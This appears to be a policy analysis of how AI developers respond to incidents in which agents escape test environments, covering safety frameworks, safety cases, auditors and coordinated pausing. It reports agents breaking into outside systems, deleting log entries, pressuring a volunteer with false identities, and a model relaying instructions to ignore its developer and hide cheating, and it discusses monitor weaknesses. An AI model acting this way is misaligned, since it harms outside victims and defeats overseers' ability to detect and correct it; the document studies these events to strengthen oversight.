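A developer can stop a model on its own computers because every request passes through them. It loses this control when it publishes the weights, since anyone can then download the model and run it on their own machines. Withdrawing the download page doesn't affect the copies people already have. Users can also retrain those copies to remove the model's safeguards, and they can delete any shutdown feature in the software around the model.

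This would prevent most of the response in the Irish case from starting. The developer would not receive an alert, because it does not monitor other people's copies. It would have no record of what the agent had done, and might not learn of the incident until a victim published an account. For the same reason, Somani and colleagues consider open models especially hard to monitor for early signs of trouble. Even if everyone agreed which model was responsible, responders would need to find the copy causing harm, because thousands of people might be using the same model legitimately.

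Cloud providers might look for the system through the hardware it uses, but this has limits. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. One common type of AI server has eight chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, or 1,128 gigabytes in total, so the model fits on a single machine. A large cloud company rents out many thousands of such machines, and one more would not stand out. Providers are more likely to notice a model that is spreading, because each new copy needs another expensive server and an account to pay for it. They might never notice a single copy on a server that somebody owns rather than rents.

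Potential victims are therefore more important when the weights are open. They can cancel stolen credentials and block an agent's access whether or not anyone knows which model it runs on. Sometimes they only need to refuse a request. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used false identities to press the volunteer in charge to accept it. The volunteer refused, a defence that worked without an off switch but relied on a person looking carefully at what the agent had sent.

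Open weights can also help responders. Hugging Face investigated the July breach with an openly available model after commercial ones had refused, and a response team that keeps such a model on its own machines can keep working if a developer's service is down. Restricting open models would therefore hinder defenders too. But a developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, so its last chance to contain that model is before release.

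## How incident response fits with the developers' safety frameworks

A developer uses its safety framework to decide whether to publish a model's weights and to guide its decisions about models it keeps on its own computers. METR came up with the idea of these frameworks in 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have since published one.

Under a safety framework, a developer tests a model for a dangerous capability, compares the result with a threshold, adds the safeguards that the threshold requires, and decides whether to continue with training or release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for hacking, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes a bottleneck that limits how many attacks people can carry out. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended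 systems without human help. OpenAI will not release a model at High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. It also requires safeguards during the development of a model at Critical, even if it never plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to senior management, which then decides. A board committee oversees the process.

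According to METR, the safety frameworks it compared also set conditions for halting development when safeguards are insufficient. They generally call for tests during training, before release and after release.

### Capability and behaviour

These rules rely on tests that estimate what a model could do if someone tried hard to make it cause harm, so that the developer can add safeguards before anyone does. Incident response begins after an agent has done something, usually without anyone asking it to. A capability threshold would flag a model that can break into a bank, even if it never attempts this unprompted, but could miss a much weaker model that enters any system whose password it happens to find.

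OpenAI already knew in July that its models were good at hacking, because it was testing that ability. But it had not rated any model Critical, the level at which its framework requires safeguards during development. The first model it flagged as possibly Critical was Astra, on 7 August. The Hugging Face breach therefore happened at a stage for which the framework had few rules.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had already raised part of this problem. It welcomed the new attention to misaligned models inside the company, but objected that the sections on safeguards did not say how confident OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked. Without a required level of confidence, it is hard to say how much contrary evidence should change the company's mind about them.

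### What the four frameworks provide

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, with OpenAI's framework, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, version 2. OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers incidents more directly. Entries with a year describe an earlier version or an outside commitment made that year, and a dash marks an unconfirmed point.

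| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is loss of control a tracked risk? | Partly, as sabotage by an AI system that people rely on | Yes, in the governance framework | Yes, as misalignment, now grouped with automated AI research | Yes, as one of three risk areas |
| Do the rules cover internal use and training? | Internal use, through Risk Reports | Internal use in part; safeguards during development at Critical | Large-scale internal use of some models (2025) | California requires it to cover internal use |
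| Does an incident force a reassessment? | Under the EU code, if it undermines earlier conclusions (2025) | As for Anthropic (2025) | As for Anthropic (2025) | It declined to sign the EU code (2025) |
| Who can order a stop? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Senior management; the board can overrule it | Internal governance bodies | — |
| Who outside is told? | Readers of its Risk Reports; outside reviewers of some reports | Authorities, under its incident procedure | Governments, if a serious risk is unmitigated (2025) | State authorities, as California requires |
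| May safeguards be relaxed because of competitors? | Yes; its commitment to delay depends on having a significant lead | Yes, under conditions | Adoption could depend on what others did (2025) | It counted only risks that its model uniquely enabled (2025) |

All four companies now recognise loss of control in some form, but they classify it differently. Regulators have evidently shaped OpenAI's governance framework, which uses the EU code's four categories of risk and the Californian law's term "critical safety incident". California requires the largest developers to explain in their frameworks how they identify and respond to such incidents, and how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk from a model that evades oversight.

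The strongest duty to reassess after an incident comes from the EU code, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025. Signatories must update their report on a model if they have reason to believe their case for its safety has been materially undermined. The code gives serious incidents and near-misses as examples, including those involving a similar model. A break-in by one company's agent could therefore require another company to reassess its own model, though the second company decides whether the models are similar and whether the incident undermines its safety case.

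Each company still decides for itself whether to stop work. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the framework's April update, praises several of the changes but calls the new governance section thin and says the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders. A company under pressure to ship a model is poorly placed to judge whether a recent incident matters. But the company also has the facts first, so someone inside has to be able to stop the work before any outsider has read them.

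### Safeguards that depend on competitors

The competitor clauses matter more after an incident, because a developer may have just discovered that it needs an expensive safeguard its rivals do not have.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's own announcement sets narrower conditions. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge any adjustment to its safeguards, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause concerns a rival's release, so it gives OpenAI no obvious reason to relax the controls on its own training runs.

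Anthropic (2026) rewrote its policy in February, separating what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over competitors. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace.

That is a serious argument about long halts, but it makes a poor rule for responding to an incident. If Anthropic's agents broke into a hospital's computer systems on Monday, a rival's release of a better model on Tuesday wouldn't change the evidence about Anthropic's model. The clause should therefore affect only how long Anthropic is willing to fall behind while it fixes the problem, not whether it reassesses the model.

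### Reading a break-in as a capability test

An incident can show that a model has crossed a threshold. A successful break-in is in one respect better evidence than a test score, because the target was real and not simplified. Test scores also tend to understate what a model can do if staff haven't found the best way to use it.

How much the developer learns depends on how difficult the action was. In the case of the French haulier, suppose the Californian developer had believed, before the break-in, that there was a 10% chance that its model was above the company's hacking threshold. If the haulier's network was well defended, a model above the threshold might get in 60% of the time and a model below it 5% of the time. The revised probability that the model is above the threshold is then

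0.10 × 0.60 ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 57%.

Now suppose the network had an easily guessed password. A model above the threshold might get in 95% of the time and one below it 80% of the time. The same calculation then gives only a 12% chance that the model is above the threshold. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how much the result depends on the network's defences. The developer can see from its own records that the agent got in, but it needs the haulier to tell it how well the network was defended before it can apply its own framework.

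If the probability reaches 57%, the developer should treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold and test it again. OpenAI took this precautionary approach with Astra when it had only preliminary evidence, without waiting to be certain that the model was Critical. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company began to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and it kept many of Astra's workloads paused until it had moved them to more secure systems.

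However, a developer should not lower its estimate just because months have passed without a known incident. A capable model may have had no occasion to break into anything, or it may have broken in without anyone noticing.

If the password was weak, developers can learn a good deal from the incident about the model's behaviour but little about its capability. A framework that assesses only capability would leave the model's rating unchanged, and management could truthfully say that the model had crossed no threshold. Control incidents therefore also need to inform the rules on safeguards and the safety case.

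### Finding which safeguard failed

A safeguard's failure should be the easiest lesson to act on once the developer has worked out which safeguard was supposed to stop the agent. OpenAI's framework requires a Safeguards Report, which the Safety Advisory Group considers alongside the report on a model's capabilities to help estimate the residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.

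That estimate often relies on several layers of protection. Suppose a developer has three, each of which misses one attempt in 20. If the layers fail independently, an agent gets past all three once in 8,000 attempts (20 × 20 × 20). If all three depend on the same server and an agent takes control of it, the rate could be close to one in 20. An incident can reveal such a shared weakness even when every layer has passed its own test. The developer should then recalculate the residual risk, because repairing one layer would leave the other two dependent on the same server.

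An incident provides no evidence about how well a safeguard works if that safeguard was switched off. The filters on OpenAI's products were not running in the July incident, so the breach was evidence only of weaknesses in the sealed test environment and in how staff handled alerts. Management may strengthen the wrong safeguards if it treats the incident as evidence that its products are unsafe, or leave the tests unchanged if it dismisses the incident because the products have filters.

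Some existing measures against human threats might also work against agents. In April, Google DeepMind raised its security standard for dangerous models to cover insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, according to the review of its framework. An agent with working credentials inside the company's network is in much the same position as a dishonest employee. Requiring two people to approve access to a model's weights should hinder both, as long as the agent cannot impersonate an approver.

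OpenAI found a gap of this kind in its monitoring. Before the breach, it had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it thought were the riskiest, and had not monitored every use of a model with tools. The breach came from an evaluation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had monitoring in most deployments, including every internal deployment that used tools.

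### Reopening the safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used these documents long before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough both to develop and to deploy.

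The benefit for incident response is that a written argument has parts that an event can contradict. Suppose the haulier case's developer had written a safety case for its tests, whose main claim was that running the agent would not seriously harm anyone outside the company. It rested on three supporting claims:

- **Alignment:** the agent rarely tries to exceed its limits.
- **Containment:** if it does try, it cannot reach outside systems.
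- **Monitoring:** if it does reach them, staff will stop it before it does serious damage.

The break-in refutes the second claim. It also weakens the third, because the agent got in on Monday and staff noticed only on Tuesday, after it had copied 2,000 customer records. The first claim could survive a single failure if "rarely" came with a number. But the agent also deleted log entries, so the developer has to re-examine its evidence that earlier runs were clean. If staff checked those runs using a log that the agent could edit, the evidence for the first claim is now doubtful too.

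The context in the definition also matters. A safety case for Anthropic's supposedly offline tests would have contained a sound argument, but for conditions that differed from the actual ones. The most useful fix would have been to check before every run that the assumptions were still true.

Safety cases can also use events that harmed nobody. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that in one incident, which OpenAI disclosed in September, an unreleased model in training passed on unauthorised instructions to ignore OpenAI's orders and conceal cheating. The incident involved no break-in and would not cross any hacking threshold, but it would weaken any safety case that assumed agents would report their own mistakes honestly.

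Ortega's proposed reporting scheme works the same way and has the same drawback, because the vaguer a safety case's claims are, the less useful it is.

### What OpenAI changed after the summer

OpenAI's most important change was to move the safety decision earlier. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents, ideally full safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under the older rules, a model below Critical could go through training and reach the release decision before it met the strictest requirements.

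The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the guidelines, which cover alignment, containment and monitoring. Developers would remove faulty tasks from the training data and avoid rewarding models that cheat. The software that grades a model's work would not have access to the model's reasoning, so that training did not teach the model to hide its intentions. Developers would store transcripts in a form that nobody could change, and a serious alert would automatically pause the run. They would track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and stop a run if the rate passed a set level. This is a new kind of threshold because it concerns whether the developer can still trust its test results.

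The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of a model inside or outside the company, which is a large exception. OpenAI also calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they cannot yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Aircraft designers can often rely on years of data about how similar parts fail, while AI developers have much less reason to assume that their next model will fail in the same ways as the last.

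By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by its own staff, and another before release to others. It relies more on sealed environments and monitoring during research, when it has less evidence of a model's alignment. It now considers training frontier models responsible only without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models attack the environment to test whether it holds against the kind of model it is meant to contain.

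The November post says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review OpenAI's decisions at each stage, and doesn't specify who decides when it will. In the August post, OpenAI promised to revise the Preparedness Framework to connect the safeguards in training and deployment. Until that revision takes effect, management can change many of the new practices more easily than it could change a published commitment.

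### A route from staff to decision-makers

OpenAI also created a way for minor incidents to reach the people who could act on them. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (September 2026) sets out how the company will track, investigate and publish cases of unexpected behaviour. The framework followed criticism of OpenAI for not disclosing its agents' activity on a dormant German wiki. The company said it had stayed silent because the activity was not a security incident, and it promised criteria for events short of a breach.

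OpenAI researchers now report misalignment incidents to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI may also publish an incident before it has finished investigating. The internal reporting process could have helped in June, when news of the agents' message board did not reach the leaders responsible for incident response. A report would still have done little unless someone checked whether the incident changed the assessment of the model. The report form should therefore include a question about which threshold, safeguard or safety claim the incident affects, and a named person should have to answer it.

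### What Anthropic changed

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July, about two weeks before the company discovered its own break-ins, so it could not have drawn on them. Most of the changes Anthropic announced in the following weeks were to its practices. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it described halting external cyber evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to giving outside evaluators a place inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

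The Risk Reports in Anthropic's existing policy are a suitable place for lessons from incidents. They describe the risks of the company's models alongside its safeguards, and some go to outside reviewers. Using a report to explain what the January and April break-ins showed about earlier assessments would be more useful than making a new general promise. For instance, Anthropic could state whether any earlier report had assumed that the test environments were offline.

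An evaluator embedded at the company may hear about an incident the same week it happens, without waiting for a periodic report. Embedding one would add little, though, if the evaluator could see only the final report or needed the company's permission to mention what that report omitted.

### Could the frameworks share a trigger?

The four companies' thresholds differ too much for a rule such as "reassess every model at High", because High is OpenAI's term and the others divide the risks differently. But a shared trigger does not need a shared threshold. It can refer to the event and leave each company to apply its own levels afterwards. A clause along these lines could go into all four frameworks:

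> If an agent takes a significant uninstructed action that breaks its operator's limits, the developer will, within ten working days, repeat any capability assessment that the action puts in doubt, test each safeguard that should have stopped it, and record which claims in its safety case no longer hold. Until then, the developer will not move any similar model to a stage with wider access.

The last sentence would keep a questionable model from reaching more users or systems, while allowing the developer to investigate the incident. It would not require the developer to stop every training run. In the haulier's case, the new version could stay in a sealed test environment, but the company could not offer it to customers until it had answered the three questions.

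Two companies could follow this clause and still reach different decisions. One might conclude that the break-in was too easy to affect its hacking threshold, and so repair its network and continue using the model. Another might treat the deleted logs as a sign of sabotage and keep the model out of use for months. The common trigger would ensure that both had asked the same questions and could show an auditor their answers.

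It would still depend on the word "significant", which the US agencies have left each organisation to define. The companies could start with a short list of events that always count, such as entering an outsider's system, disabling a monitor, or copying a model's weights without permission. They could add to it as they learned from cases it missed.

On 1 December OpenAI went further and proposed shared thresholds, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a post by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model has reached a threshold. It did not specify where the threshold should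 be or how a developer would pass the check.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better prediction. If a model gives the actual next words probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ). A model that gives each correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. The measure takes little compute and is hard to dispute, provided everyone uses the same text and divides it into words in the same way. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so perplexity might not reflect the improvement that made the agents of 2026 dangerous.

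How well people can monitor a model is a more promising basis for a shared limit, because incidents provide direct evidence about it. If a developer's monitor caught 17 of 20 known oversteps, its measured detection rate would be 85%. The true rate is probably lower, because the count excludes oversteps that nobody noticed. A developer can reduce this bias by having staff secretly insert harmless examples of misbehaviour and counting how many the monitor finds. A common rule could then require a detection rate of, say, 95% before a model moved to wider use, and a new measurement after any incident that the monitor missed.

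### What auditors could add under the White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems. The controls should ensure, among other things, that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding.

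The third layer addresses whether a company's safeguards are adequate, which Wijk and colleagues' investigation at OpenAI did not cover. Under the accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An auditor could therefore ask why staff let the June run continue.

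The UK AI Security Institute's test environment and OpenAI's June monitor both worked as intended, but an auditor who checks only whether each control does so could approve a system that agents can still escape. The audit should also cover whether the company changed its assessment after an incident and whether the evidence supports the new assessment.

Auditors could check three things that a company checks badly for itself: whether its list of incidents is complete, whether it followed its own framework after each one, and whether staff can stop a live batch of agents in an unannounced test. Completeness is hard to check by reading transcripts at random. If break-ins were as rare as Anthropic's first three, an auditor who read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have only about a 4% chance of finding any. The auditor would do better to compare the agents' logs with network records,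 or to plant some examples and see how many the company reports.

The accord creates neither a common auditor appointed by the government nor a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and agree with it on what to examine. None of the four layers requires the company to publish the results, which go to its own board committee. If the report is bad, the board can order a halt, but it can also take no action.

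The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They could use those meetings to adopt a common trigger and to give every auditor the same minimum access: the full list of alerts, the original logs, the current safety case and the staff who handled each incident. They could also let auditors warn one another about a fault in a shared evaluator's tests without naming the client that found it. A single auditor for the whole industry would spot such a fault sooner, but its blind spots would affect every company.

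### How much should be common?

Each company has good reasons to keep its own framework. Meta has released models that anyone can download, so it needs stricter checks before release than a company that can withdraw a model. Anthropic and OpenAI run different training systems, and a safeguard that works for one may be useless for the other. Nobody yet knows the right thresholds for loss of control. If all developers adopted the same threshold, they could all be wrong together, whereas different frameworks let them learn from one another. A common standard that needs everyone's agreement is also likely to be only about as strict as the least willing company will accept.

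The case for a common standard is strongest when an incident affects people outside the company. The haulier suffers the same break-in, and has the same interest in a proper reassessment, whichever developer's agent was responsible. Outsiders cannot easily compare four companies that use different words for the same failure. Common rules would also weaken the argument for the competitor clauses, because a company could more readily accept a two-week delay after an incident if its rivals would face the same delay after theirs.

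The companies can therefore leave capability thresholds and technical safeguards to their own frameworks for now and agree on what happens after an incident. They would need a common list of events that count as incidents, the three questions about thresholds, safeguards and safety cases, and a deadline for answering them. They would also need to agree not to relax a safeguard because of a competitor while an incident that cast doubt on that safeguard is still under review. OpenAI's clause might already prevent this if the company applied it strictly. Anthropic's clause would need an explicit exception, since a company can lose its lead during an investigation.

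## Whether one developer's incident should make others pause

A developer whose agents have broken into another organisation has good reason to stop some of its own work. It is less obvious that its competitors should stop too. As far as anyone knows, their agents have done nothing wrong, and the competitors can gain customers and time by carrying on.

### What stopped in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused work more than once in 2026. The table lists the main pauses up to early December.

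| Developer | What stopped | Why | How long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Cyber evaluations, then some riskier training environments | Signs that its own agents had reached the internet | From 23 July; several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models meant for release, and its largest planned training run | The Hugging Face breach and concern about Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August |
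| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training had reached the internet | 11 days, ending 1 October |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | To improve security and alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | It wants to get better at detecting misuse | No end date |

The law firm Holland & Knight's guide *AI Pacing Agreements* says that OpenAI also slowed its development work more broadly after the breach. The dates for that first pause come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

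OpenAI used its September pause to have teams of agents attack its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it then restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models.

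These results suggest that the 11 days were useful, but OpenAI reported them itself. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

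Anthropic's longest delay was to pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident or suspected incident prompted the delay. Anthropic says it has used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and over 100 more staff will follow. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the lost time.

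Outsiders cannot easily check whether Anthropic delayed pretraining. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. It still accepts that Anthropic changed its schedule in some way, because the company disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

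There is no public evidence that any developer stopped work purely because of another's incident. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause, though it may not have known about the pause. While Anthropic was delaying its next model, Google kept releasing new ones. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Anthropic, counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November. Release dates are weak evidence of what a company was training at the time, so Google may have paused something without announcing it.

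The nearest thing to a pause spreading between companies happened in July. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations because of what it found.

### Coordinated pausing

The idea that developers should stop together is older than these incidents. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of GovAI proposed a scheme with five steps:

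1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers receive notice of the discovery and pause related work of their own.
4. Developers analyse the capability and put adequate precautions in place.
5. They resume the paused work only when they meet certain safety thresholds.

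Suppose a developer finds that its model can take over a hospital's network without help. The developer stops training the model on hacking tasks and tells its competitors, who stop training theirs on similar tasks. Together they work out which tasks produced the skill and how to contain it. They resume this training once their monitors catch an agreed share of attempted break-ins. Work on translation or medical advice continues throughout, because the scheme covers only related activities.

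Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of coordinated pausing. In the loosest, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In the second, developers agree in advance to pause under certain conditions. In the third, they all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any one of their models fails the auditor's tests. In the strictest, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each took something like the second step independently, usually after an event rather than a failed test. The third step did not happen. For the fifth step, each company decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough.

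An incident is harder to use as a trigger for a pause than a failed test. A test identifies a particular capability, and other developers can run the same test. After a break-in, nobody may know for weeks whether the cause was the model, its training or a badly configured machine, so other developers can't tell which of their activities are related. They could at first pause only similar tests while they search their own records. A few days would be enough for a useful first search, since Anthropic found three of its four incidents within a day.

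### The calls to slow down

Most of the 2026 proposals concern the general speed of AI development, not the response to a particular incident. In late July, employees of the leading developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It launched with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and soon had more than 1,200. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI research.

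The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, also reads it as a request to prepare a mechanism for later. The long list of signatures is therefore weaker evidence of support for an actual pause than it may seem, because a signatory may want the mechanism prepared without wanting to use it yet.

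Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that developers must improve their models more slowly because AI was speeding up its own development and because of the Hugging Face breach. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet, and he wanted every frontier company to act as if the breach "had happened to them". He wanted the companies to take enough time to make their models safe, with outsiders checking that they had, but he did not mean that they should all stop training.

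His plan has three steps. First, each company gives embedded outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Then companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments seek an agreement that includes authoritarian states. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he would link the pace to checkpoints. Once a model reached a set level of capability, its development could continue only with evidence that it had particular safety properties. This is close to the fifth step of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, but the trigger is a company's own progress rather than another company's accident.

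Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately, without waiting for its competitors. The evaluators would be able to use its offices and systems, investigate incidents, and publish their findings subject to limited restrictions. Such evaluators matter for any joint pause because a developer that pauses needs to know that the others have paused too.

The replies were mostly favourable within the industry:

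- **Sam Altman** of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace development. Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*, quotes his promise on evaluators: "we will do the same". Altman also said that the shift to safety would have a cost worth paying, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026).
- **Demis Hassabis** of Google DeepMind expressed support, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*, which does not mention a matching pledge from him.
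- **Elon Musk** of xAI endorsed the call but thought that research was unlikely to slow. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he expected companies could withhold new capabilities from release instead.
- **Mark Zuckerberg** of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model of its own over safety and security concerns.

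President Trump dismissed the safety concerns as a "hoax", according to Business Today. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Trump signed the White House accord on outside auditors later that month, so he opposed a slowdown but not every kind of outside check.

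Musk's distinction is important for control incidents. Withholding a model from the public protects people from misuse, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test. Delaying a release while training and testing continued at full speed would not have reduced the risk of such a break-in.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed a law under which developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety work. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds this hopelessly inadequate, and supposes that only six more generations of models might separate the start of rapid self-improvement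 from a dangerous level of capability. Six waits would total 84 days under Anthropic's policy, and 12 to 18 months even under Amodei's proposed law.

The evaluator pledge has made more progress. Anthropic agreed to METR's assessment in October, and METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. But thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. An evaluator with partial access could probably confirm that a large training run had stopped, but would find it much harder to confirm that nobody had moved the same work into smaller projects.

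OpenAI published its own proposal within hours of Amodei's second essay. Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'* quotes the company's argument that shared standards are needed so that more cautious companies are not put "at a competitive disadvantage". According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

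### A model with two companies

In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compared the developers' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. A small model with invented numbers illustrates when the comparison holds.

Two companies must each decide whether to pause. A serious accident at either would cost both companies 100 each, because regulators and customers would turn on both. Each company that pauses lowers the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points, which reduces each company's expected loss by 3. Pausing costs a company 4. A company that pauses alone loses a further 5 in business to its rival, which gains 5.

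Each pause cuts the probability by 3 points. If both companies pause, it falls by 6 points, and each company gains 6 − 4 = 2 compared with both continuing. If only A pauses, A gets 3 − 4 − 5 = −6 and B gets 3 + 5 = 8. The table shows A's result in each case, and the results if a pause cuts the probability by 10 points instead.

| What the companies do | A's result, 3-point cut | A's result, 10-point cut |
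| --- | --- | --- |
| Both continue | 0 | 0 |
| Only A pauses | −6 | 1 |
| Only B pauses | 8 | 15 |
| Both pause | 2 | 16 |

With a 3-point cut, A does better by continuing than by pausing, whatever B does. If B pauses, A gets 8 by continuing and 2 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 0 by continuing and −6 by pausing. B faces the same choice, so both continue and get 0, although each would get 2 if both paused.

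An alarming incident might persuade both companies that their systems are more dangerous than they had thought, and that a pause would cut the probability by 10 points. A would then do better by pausing whatever B does. Pausing gives it 16 rather than 15 if B pauses, and 1 rather than 0 if B continues, so neither company would need an agreement in order to pause.

More generally, if a pause cuts the probability by *r* points, pausing changes a company's own result by *r* − 9. The 9 consists of the 4 it loses by pausing and the 5 it either loses to a rival that continues or fails to win from a rival that pauses. If both pause, each gains 2*r* − 4, so a joint pause is worthwhile when *r* is above 2, but a company will pause alone only when *r* is above 9. An agreement helps when *r* is between 2 and 9. In the 3-point case, a penalty of more than 6 for continuing would make the agreement hold,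 provided somebody could detect a breach.

The two companies will rarely learn the same thing from one incident. Suppose that A's agents have broken out, so a pause at A would cut the probability by 10 points, but a pause at B would cut it by only 3. A pauses and gets 1, while B continues and gets 15. That roughly matches what happened in 2026. If B paused as well, each would get 9, so A would gain 8 and B would lose 6. B has no reason to pause unless it learns that its own models have the same fault, in which case its pause would cut the probability by closer to 10 points. Telling competitors how to check for the fault could therefore do more than asking them to pause.

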